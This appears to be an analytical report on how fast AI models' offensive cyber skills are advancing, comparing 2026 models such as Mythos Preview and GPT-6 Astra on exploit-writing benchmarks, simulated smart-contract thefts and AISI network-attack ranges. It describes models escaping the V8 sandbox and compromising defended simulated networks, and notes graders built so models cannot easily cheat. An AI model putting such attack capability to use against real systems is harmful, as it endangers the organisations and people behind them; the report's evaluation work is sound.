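The step from 155 to 165 adds 4 percentage points on the easy test and 46 on the hard one. Small errors also matter far more near the maximum. On the easy test, the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 3.5 points of capability, or three months of progress if the index gains 14 points a year. On the hard test, the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to less than a week of progress.

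Faulty questions add to the problem. If 5% of the questions on the easy test are impossible, a model that scores 94% has solved nearly every question that can be solved. An analyst who takes 100% as the maximum will place that model about nine points, or nearly eight months, lower than one who takes 95%. Epoch AI lowered the maximum to 95% for one benchmark and to 65% for another. It still suspects that the first is essentially saturated. For the second, it found that any maximum of 50% or more gave much the same result.

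Saturation also helps explain why some people saw no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks they first used were close to saturated. Some of the results also came from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The gap became visible once testers had harder benchmarks and the April version of the model. AISI's narrow suite can't show this gap because both models are at its limit.

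The two intervals overlap between three and five months. An error in the trend line would shift both models together, though, so the gap between them may be more certain than the overlap suggests. The choice of benchmarks in the index is a larger concern. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from two new tests of exploit writing, AISI's cyber ranges and one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, so a different selection could give a different lead. Epoch AI also found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so its seven-month estimate mainly measures exploit development and doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities.

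### The slope ratio in Anthropic's system card

For Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index of general capability, which uses the same method on a much wider range of tests. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. It covers all kinds of skill, not just cyber skill.

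Anthropic used the index to test whether its models were improving faster than before. It chose an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to its best models before that point and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Three breakpoints gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

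The range is wide because the ratio depends on how long before the new model the breakpoint falls. For example, a new model might be six points above a trend of 15 points a year. If the breakpoint is two months earlier, capability has risen 8.5 points in two months, which is a rate of 51 points a year and a ratio of 3.4. If it is five months earlier, the ratio is about 2, and if it is a year earlier, the ratio is 1.4. The model is 4.8 months ahead of the trend in all three cases. A high ratio would be good evidence of lasting acceleration if several models had followed the steeper line, but in April there was only Mythos Preview.

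Anthropic later gave a more direct measure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which a reader quotes in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A line through eight Anthropic models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it. This puts Mythos Preview about five months ahead of the trend, within the range of four to six and a half months estimated by eye from the earlier graph.

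The error bars on Mythos Preview's score are large. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model's ability precisely, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release date, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. If most had, Mythos Preview's lead would be unremarkable. The system card describes this check but reports no figures from it.

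### Near the trend in general, above it in cyber

In May 2026, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart of software time horizons, with a horizon of about 16 hours at a 50% success rate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the reaction was overblown. He cites a graph by Ramez Naam on which Mythos Preview is "not actually far off trend" on Epoch AI's general index. He also objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability and that METR's chart covers only software tasks.

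Marcus's objection to the 50% bar also applies to Lyptus's horizons. It is weaker against AISI's, which use 80%, although many jobs need far higher reliability than that. AISI also calculated that including Mythos Preview in METR's data for 80% success shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, which gives Marcus some support. But one model can change a fitted slope only a little, so Mythos Preview could still be some months ahead of the trend.

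Naam's graph is weaker evidence. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam said he used a Claude Opus model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale. Most of the older models' scores on the graph match the public figures, but at least one does not.

Even if the graph is right, it may not conflict with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while Epoch AI's trend follows the best model from any developer. If Anthropic's earlier models were typically four months behind the best in the industry, a model five months ahead of Anthropic's trend would be only one month ahead of the industry's.

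The public index is also too imprecise to confirm or rule out a difference of a few months. Epoch AI finds that scores on its general index have risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The 90% intervals for individual models from late 2024 and early 2025 are roughly three to five points wide, which equals two and a half to four and a half months of progress at that rate.

A model can also be close to the trend in general capability and well above it in cyber. Suppose cyber tests make up 5% of a general index, and a new model is ten points above the trend line on them and on the line everywhere else. If the index works roughly like an average, the model's overall score is half a point above the line. The line rises 14 points a year, so that is a lead of about two weeks. On an index of only the cyber tests, rising at the same rate, the model would be more than eight months ahead. Marcus's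 claim about general capability is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's finding about cyber.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview's cyber skills ran ahead of its general ones. Anthropic's estimate of the general lead, about five months, is well within Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months for the cyber lead, so one broad improvement could account for both. If Naam's graph is right, the cyber lead was much larger than the general one. Anthropic's claim that the model's hacking ability followed from general improvements would then need narrowing, because only some general skills could have improved enough to explain it. Coding is the obvious candidate, and Marcus himself calls Mythos Preview "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors".

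### GPT-6 Astra and the months since April

No comparable trend fit seems to include GPT-6 Astra yet. The closest evidence is from Irregular, whose *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for Astra on a test of complete attacks, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. But a capability trend follows the best model from any developer, and Sol was not the best on this test. Epoch AI lists a score of 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. If the test has stayed the same, Astra's gain over the previous best was 22 percentage points, about two-thirds of its gain over Sol.

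AISI's missed forecasts are another sign of unexpected progress. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve its newest cyber range. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it. Cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them. In December, AISI called the rate of progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The missed forecasts are strong evidence that AISI underestimated progress, but they don't show how many months ahead of the trend Astra was.

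In principle, later models can show whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or a sign of faster growth, a question AISI left open in May. If it was a single jump and growth then continued at the old rate, later record-setting models should be about as far ahead of the old trend as Mythos Preview was. If growth has become faster, the lead should widen. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the old cyber trend reaches Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, so a model that only matched it in September would still have been two months ahead. Astra scored 59% on the test of complete attacks, about twice Mythos Preview's 29%, so it was probably more than two months ahead. But one test cannot show whether its lead was longer than Mythos Preview's seven months.

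Anthropic's next models seem closer to the old trend. Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the earlier line on Anthropic's general index, which is a lead of less than a month and within the error bars. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8, whose system card appeared in late May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Neither model counts towards the trend of best models, because neither beat Mythos Preview, but they are evidence that the jump did not immediately speed up progress in the rest of Anthropic's range.

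### What the fits cannot settle

All of these trends rest on few models, and Anthropic's line has only eight. This makes it hard to tell how much scatter is normal, which the definition of a trend break depends on. By chance alone, the newest of nine models would be the furthest above the line about one time in nine. GPT-5.5's lead makes chance a less likely explanation, since a different company trained it. However, AISI tested both models on the same tasks, and Epoch AI's index, which combines published scores, includes some of AISI's results. A peculiarity of AISI's tasks could therefore have raised both models' scores in both analyses.

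The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, but have the weakest data. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. If experts need half as long for these tasks as AISI assumes, the newest models' time horizons could be overstated by up to a factor of two, equivalent to 4.7 months of lead over the trend. An error that affected every task equally would not change the lead, because the trend would shift by the same factor.

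Another weakness of an index is that equal steps on it need not be equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index with IQ in this respect, since the size of each interval depends on the assumptions of the underlying statistical model. This matters most for a record-setting AI model, because measuring its lead requires extending the trend line to scores that no earlier model had reached. If the same gain in ability adds more points at the top of the scale, steady progress will look like a jump.

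Finally, the slope of the trend depends on the start date the analyst chooses. On Epoch AI's general index, models without built-in reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A model 7 points above the trend line is therefore 6 months ahead at the newer rate, but 14 months ahead at the older one.

Starting the trend line in late 2024 is reasonable, because reasoning models really changed how AI systems work. But an analyst who starts a new line after every acceleration will never find a lasting trend break. If progress stays fast, someone fitting a curve in 2027 may well start it in April 2026, which would put Mythos Preview on the trend.

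## Tests of hacking puzzles and exploit writing

Mythos Preview improved unevenly, which an index combining many tests does not show. It was somewhat better than earlier models on hacking puzzles and a test of triggering known flaws, but it regularly succeeded on tests of exploit writing, where earlier models had almost always failed.

### Puzzles and crash tests

Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTFs, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI describes its CTF results as "continued improvement" and uses "significant improvement" only for the results on its network ranges. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives approximate scores of 95% on technical non-expert tasks, 85% on apprentice tasks and 93% on practitioner tasks. On the two easiest levels, the article places Mythos Preview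 in a leading group with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

The model did worse on apprentice tasks than on the harder practitioner tasks, probably because AISI set a much smaller token budget for the easier levels. If so, some of the failures at those levels reflect the budget more than the model's skill.

Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions, no longer distinguishes between the best models. Anthropic ran 35 of the puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten attempts. But Opus 4.6 already had a perfect score, so the test could not have shown any improvement.

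CyberGym, which contains 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, is closer to real security work. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it and crashes the program, but it does not have to turn the crash into an attack. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, gives 51% for the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview therefore improved on Opus 4.6 by about as much as Opus 4.6 had improved on Opus 4.5.

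Even that step may be overstated. Anthropic later reported a score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which reduces the gap from 16.5 points to about 9. Epoch AI uses this later score in its cyber index. The model was the same both times, so the extra seven points must have come from a change in how Anthropic ran or scored the test.

The revision shows how much a score can depend on elicitation. If Anthropic had already improved its set-up when it tested Mythos Preview, part of the original gap came from the set-up rather than the model. Scoring errors have a similar effect. On Cybench, Anthropic found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong, so some of its earlier scores were too low. The revised CyberGym gap is also uncertain, because Mythos Preview might score higher too if Anthropic tested it in the new way. A fair comparison requires running both models again under the same conditions.

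The remaining failures on CyberGym are hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and says the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. If any crash counted, frontier models would succeed on at least 95% of the tasks, so many of Mythos Preview's failures may be crashes caused by the wrong flaw.

### Exploits for Firefox

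Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned the task into a fixed test of 250 attempts, five at each of 50 groups of crashes. An attempt earns full marks if the exploit can copy a secret file, and half marks if it gains partial control. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

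In the often-quoted comparison of 181 exploits with 2, the 181 therefore came from a test of exactly 250 attempts and the 2 from an earlier experiment of "several hundred". This difference hardly matters, though, because Opus 4.6 did no better on the 250-attempt test. *Firefox 147*, which transcribes the system card's charts, gives full success rates of 0.8% for Opus 4.6, or two attempts in 250, and 72.4% for Mythos Preview.

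However, the 250 attempts were far from independent tests. Anthropic found that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the attempt had started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, and Opus 4.6's fell to about zero. If Mozilla had fixed the two flaws one version earlier, both models would seldom have written a full exploit in the same test.

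Even without the two flaws, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6. Its improvement was therefore broad, but the ninety-fold difference in full exploits came mostly from those two flaws. The test also left out Firefox's process sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised web page can do, so the exploits faced weaker defences than they would in a real browser.

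### ExploitBench and the rung that gave way

A test that scores more stages of an attack can show where each model gets stuck. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and leaves V8's usual defences on. The model gets the developers' fix for the flaw and 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one action. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. It repeats each check three times with a different memory layout and gives credit only if the exploit works every time, so exploits that depend on a memory address copied from an earlier run fail.

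The 16 capabilities fall into five ascending tiers. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs. For the top tier, it counts only flaws on which the model achieved the tier's final capability.

| Furthest capability | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the faulty code | 41 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
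| Triggers the flaw | 24 | 23 | 27 | 37 |
| Gains some control inside the V8 sandbox | 12 | 16 | 13 | 35 |
| Gains some control outside the V8 sandbox | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Runs code of its choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The V8 sandbox is a barrier around the memory that a web page's code uses. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, often gained some control inside it but never got out. GPT-5.5 got out twice. Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox with 35 flaws, got out with 21 of them, and ran its own code with 18 of those 21.

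This looks like the last missing skill described earlier, but Mythos Preview also improved on the lower rungs. If Opus 4.7 had kept its own results up to the sandbox and then matched Mythos Preview's rate of 18 in 35, it would have completed about six exploits. That estimate may be too low, since the 12 flaws it got that far with were probably among the easier ones. Failure at the sandbox explains why Opus 4.7 scored zero, while gains on the lower rungs explain much of why Mythos Preview scored as high as 18. Testers could check this directly by giving an older model a working sandbox escape and seeing whether it finishes the exploit.

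The sandbox is still the hardest step of the ladder for Mythos Preview. The model got past it with 21 flaws and failed there with the other 14. Lee and Brumley write that the model shows no boundary within the ladder, but they base this on only those 21 flaws.

Lee and Brumley also argue that the other models failed because they lacked reasoning ability, not because they ran short of turns, since failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. However, a model can also leave turns unused because it gives up too soon, so they repeated the test with automatic prompts that told models to keep going or submit what they had. The prompts raised GPT-5.5's count inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, cut Gemini's from 16 to 8, and left Opus 4.7's at 12. No public model ran its own code in this version of the test. Elicitation can therefore change a model's results a lot on the middle rungs,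 but this form of it had almost no effect at the top.

Two papers give different figures for the top rung. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) combines the runs with and without these prompts, and reports that Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. It succeeded with 18 flaws without the prompts and 16 with them, but only 13 flaws are in both sets, so some of its successes evidently depend on chance or on the prompts. Cheng and colleagues, who work on security at Anthropic, say that the only other model to reach the top rung did so with two flaws, using a proprietary scaffold (software that gives a model tools and manages its work). Lee and Brumley's preprint, published a week earlier, records one such success, by GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex.

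The comparison with Opus 4.7 probably exaggerates the jump. According to The Decoder, Anthropic deliberately scaled back that model's cyber capabilities. But Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, got no further than Opus 4.7. Models also use different amounts of computation in 300 turns, which may distort the comparison further. A run cost an average of $204 with Mythos Preview, $51 with GPT-5.5 and $30 with Opus 4.7, although prices per token also differ.

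Public write-ups of these flaws exist, so the models may have learned from them. Checking each exploit under several memory layouts prevents simple copying but does not rule out a remembered method. Memorization seems unlikely in at least one case, because Mythos Preview carried out an approach to one flaw that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier public exploit had discussed privately and rejected as too complex.

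### ExploitGym and the choice of comparison

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software, with 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model receives an input that triggers it and has two hours to write an exploit that can read a secret. Most results come from tests with common defences switched off. An attempt succeeds only if an AI judge decides the exploit used the intended flaw. With one attempt per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15.

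The size of the gap depends on the comparison model and on what counts as success:

| Model | Used the intended flaw | Used any flaw | Used the intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |

Before Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 was the best model from any developer on this test. Mythos Preview's increase over GPT-5.4 is about threefold, compared with tenfold over Opus 4.6. A threefold increase is still large, but a forecaster who followed only Anthropic's models would have been much more surprised than one who also followed OpenAI's.

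The last column supports the opposite conclusion. Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with the defences on, and Mythos Preview succeeded fifteen times as often as GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4's three successes are too few for a reliable ratio. In V8, Mythos Preview succeeded 17 times, GPT-5.5 three times and GPT-5.4 never. These counts agree with the ExploitBench results, though the two tests may share some flaws.

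If any flaw counts, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are almost level, at 226 and 210. This looser count may be a better measure of risk, because an attacker usually doesn't care which flaw gives access. The stricter count is more useful to a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12, and no other model had more than one.

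The time limit also affects the ratio. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour, at roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. A shorter limit would have narrowed the gap, and a longer one would have widened it. Scores could still rise a lot, since the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit with defences off. At the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 27% of the exploitable flaws.

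### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

SCONE-bench measures exploit writing by how much money a model can steal in a simulation. Its targets are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and pay them out by fixed rules. The model looks for a flaw in a contract and tries to steal the funds in a local copy of the blockchain. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after every tested model's training data ended, so the models could not remember the thefts. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

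Cheng and colleagues fit a trend in which the revenue of Anthropic's models doubled every 1.1 months before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. At the faster rate, revenue grows about sevenfold in two months and about 145,000-fold in a year. A year of that growth would turn $35 million into roughly $5 trillion, but the 12 contracts hold a fixed amount of money. Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract, so its revenue can grow only if it takes more from each one. The researchers expect the trend to flatten eventually.

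Revenue is a reasonable measure of harm, because thieves care about money and a model earns more by using a flaw efficiently, but it is a poor measure of skill. The value of a theft depends on how much the contract held and on that day's exchange rate, neither of which affects how hard the flaw is to exploit. With only 12 contracts, one or two that hold a lot of money can decide the ranking. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from being the only model to exploit every contract, including one that no other model managed. If that contract had been nearly empty, the same skill would have produced a smaller lead.

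The 0.7-month doubling time also can't show whether Mythos Preview broke the trend, because the fit includes Mythos Preview and only a few other models. Epoch AI's index uses the share of contracts exploited, which is less sensitive to a single large balance. But Mythos Preview scored 100% on that measure, so it is saturated too.

### Why the revealing tests came late

The tests available in April were mostly too easy. Cybench left Mythos Preview no room to improve on Opus 4.6, however much better it was at writing exploits. CyberGym left more room, but both tests measured skills other than exploit writing. A model can solve a puzzle or trigger a crash without being able to get past a modern browser's defences, so even a harder version of CyberGym might have failed to show the jump.

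Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in May. One reason for the delay is that a realistic exploit test takes a lot of work. ExploitBench needs nine builds of V8 for each flaw, plus grading software that models can't easily cheat.

A test that no model can pass yet is also hard to justify, because scores of zero could mean either that the task is beyond the models or that the test is broken. Lee and Brumley settle this question for ExploitBench with results from Mythos Preview, the model that made the jump. Its successes show that a model can complete the task within 300 turns.

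Tests built this late are a poor guide to the trend. If nearly every older model scores zero, a steady rise in ability before April looks like no progress followed by a jump, as with any all-or-nothing score. ExploitBench's lower rungs reduce this problem because they record partial progress. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both older than Mythos Preview, could already gain some control inside the sandbox with 10 and 16 of the flaws, respectively, which a count of finished exploits would have missed.

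The researchers may also, perhaps unintentionally, have chosen tasks that suited the strongest models of that spring. A difference in ability affects scores most on tasks that the stronger model can sometimes do and the weaker one almost never can. Choosing such tasks would make the gap look larger than it would on a test designed a year earlier without knowledge of these models, but it would not make the gap false.

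### Who ran the tests

AISI ran its CTFs itself. For the other tests, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview, and the amount of outside checking varied.

| Test | Who ran Mythos Preview | Outside check of the results |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTFs | AISI | AISI is independent of Anthropic |
| Cybench, CyberGym and Firefox | Anthropic | None reported |
| ExploitBench | Anthropic | Lee and Brumley verified the results from transcripts |
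| ExploitGym | Anthropic | A Claude model judged which flaw each exploit used |
| SCONE-bench | Anthropic | None reported, but the code and data are public |

R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) makes the same point about the system card as a whole. Anthropic used its own test software for Mythos Preview and took rival models' scores from their developers' publications, so differences in test set-up may explain part of the gaps in scores.

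The largest jumps thus appeared in tests run by the company that makes the model. That is a reason for caution, but bias alone is unlikely to explain them. Anthropic also ran CyberGym and Cybench, where the gains were moderate or absent. It gave its ExploitBench transcripts to Lee and Brumley, whose software had graded the exploits without an AI judge. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 came fairly close to Mythos Preview in runs that Anthropic did not carry out.

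ExploitGym has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues say that every model had identical prompts. If Wang and colleagues are right, the extra instructions may explain some of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. The second weakness is that only the Claude judge assessed Anthropic's runs, while for most models two AI judges assessed each successful exploit and people resolved their disagreements. When Wang and colleagues compared the Claude judge with human experts, it wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that had used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to change the overall result.

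### Later models

By September 2026, the Firefox test was almost saturated. Anthropic reports 221 working exploits in 250 attempts for Mythos 5, the June model, and 245 for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The best score from an Anthropic model had gone from under 1% to 98% in about seven months. Anthropic had also dropped CyberGym from its system cards because it considered that test saturated.

Mythos 5.1 ran its own code in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs (54%), counting those with and without prompts, so the benchmark still has room to measure improvement. Anthropic gives no figure for Mythos Preview on this measure, but its rate would have been at most 41% even if it had succeeded in every run on each flaw where earlier results show it reached the top at least once. Mythos 5.1 also beat Mythos 5 on a revised ExploitGym with 869 flaws. However, each model judged its own exploits in these newer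 runs, which is weaker evidence than a separate judge would give.

No one seems to have published results for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, ExploitGym or the Firefox test. Astra scored 59% on Irregular's test, but that test measures complete attacks, so the score does not show whether Astra's advantage comes from writing exploits, planning or recovering after mistakes. Running Astra on ExploitBench would show whether it gets past the V8 sandbox more often than the Mythos models, or mainly does better on the earlier steps.

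Claude Opus 5, released between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, provides new evidence on whether exploit writing follows from general skill. It scored 160.7 on Anthropic's general index and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, a difference well within the error bars. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90.0%, but it produced only 131 full exploits, compared with 221 for Mythos 5.

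The same pattern appears in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which models look for flaws in fully updated open-source programs and try to exploit them. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 each caused at least a crash in about 80% of attempts. The top grade requires control over what the program does next, and Opus 5 reached it on 4 targets while Mythos 5 reached it on 13. On an earlier and larger version of the test, Mythos Preview reached the top grade on 10 targets and Opus 4.6 on none.

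Two models can therefore be about equal in general capability and in triggering flaws, yet differ greatly in finishing exploits. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes Opus 5's weaker offensive skills partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. If that is right, Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's skills arose from general improvements is at best incomplete. Even without explicit training in hacking, the choice of training material could determine how much general ability turns into exploit writing. Opus 5 may also differ from Mythos 5 in size and other ways, so the comparison is suggestive, but it would take a controlled experiment to settle the question.

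## Simulated attacks on whole networks

A working exploit gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker also has to explore it, move from machine to machine and recover when something fails, often over many hours. Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test these skills together. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's main range for the first time. By December, two newer models had solved a much harder range in every run they finished.

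### How a range works

AISI's experts build a range from virtual machines that imitate an organisation's network. They place weaknesses in it so that exploiting one opens the way to the next. This planted route guarantees that the attack is possible and lets testers count the steps an attacker completes. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 hosts (computers and servers) on four subnets (sections of the network), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

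A run on The Last Ones starts with the model already having access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could break in from outside. The model works from a machine with standard security tools, using simple software that lets it alternate between reasoning and acting. McFadyen and colleagues describe the goal as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database.

AISI groups the 32 steps into nine milestones of three or four steps each, so a model can get several steps further than its predecessor without reaching a new milestone. Neither count reflects difficulty, so six extra steps might all be easy or might include the one that had stopped every earlier model.

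A model that gets more attempts is more likely to finish at least once. AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so comparing them is fair in this respect. Several older models, including Opus 4.5, had only five attempts at that limit. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were limited to 10 million tokens, and every model that has finished needed at least three times that many.

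With no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, a model can keep trying one thing after another, which rewards persistence over stealth. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders. It takes AISI's results for Mythos Preview as a sign that ranges of passive, vulnerable systems may soon be saturated.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

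On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It and GPT-5.5 each finished the range in three of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to how hard it is. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Cooling Tower has only seven steps. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones, which has 32, twice as often. If all the steps within each range were equally hard, the checkpoint would have failed about 1.6% of the steps in The Last Ones and 16% of those in Cooling Tower.

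Ranges seem to measure something that isolated tasks miss. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On AISI's short cyber tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. But on the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. Still, the result fits those for Mythos Preview, which improved moderately on puzzles and much more on the network attack.

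AISI's graphs of average progress show where models get stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the graphs cannot show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going.

Long runs don't cost much. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. AISI's token limit is already much higher than the 2.5 million it allows on short tasks, but an attacker such as a criminal group could afford to go far beyond it or to make many more than ten attempts.

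### A jump between two checkpoints

The newer checkpoint doubled the success rate on The Last Ones from 30% to 60% without a new model release. If failures are equally likely throughout an attack, this increase requires a time horizon about 2.4 times as long. AISI estimated in February that time horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate the increase is nearly six months of progress.

With ten attempts each, that estimate is very uncertain. If the two checkpoints were equally able, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. Cooling Tower adds some evidence, since the newer checkpoint succeeded there three times and the earlier one never did. If the earlier checkpoint also made ten attempts, that result would happen by chance about 10% of the time. Both differences favour the newer checkpoint, and Epoch AI's comparison of an early checkpoint with the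 April version also found an improvement, so the gain is probably real, though its size is unclear.

A test result applies to a particular checkpoint, even when people quote it under the model's name. A different checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in AISI's next round of tests, although anyone relying on AISI's April report would have thought the model could not.

Outside testers need time to run a cyber range and study the results, but if they wait for the final version of a model, they may have little time before launch. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November. Testers can run many attempts in parallel over four days, but no single attempt can last longer than that.

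A developer could reduce the problem by telling outside testers how each checkpoint differs from the released version, and by repeating a few of the hardest tests on that version. Repeating the test on one range would be enough to catch a large change. The information about checkpoints would also help analysts who fit trends, because they could date each result by its checkpoint.

### Zero Energy

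In April, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. AISI published the results for it on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest press account of its design. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the UK's National Cyber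 Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route. The models started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and prove it by recovering a protected form of its administrator's password. They were told this goal but given no hints about how to reach it.

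Without a planted route, the test is more realistic, but the builders can't be sure the range has a solution. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* cites a summary saying that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal. As with ExploitBench, only the successful runs proved that the task was possible.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
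|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

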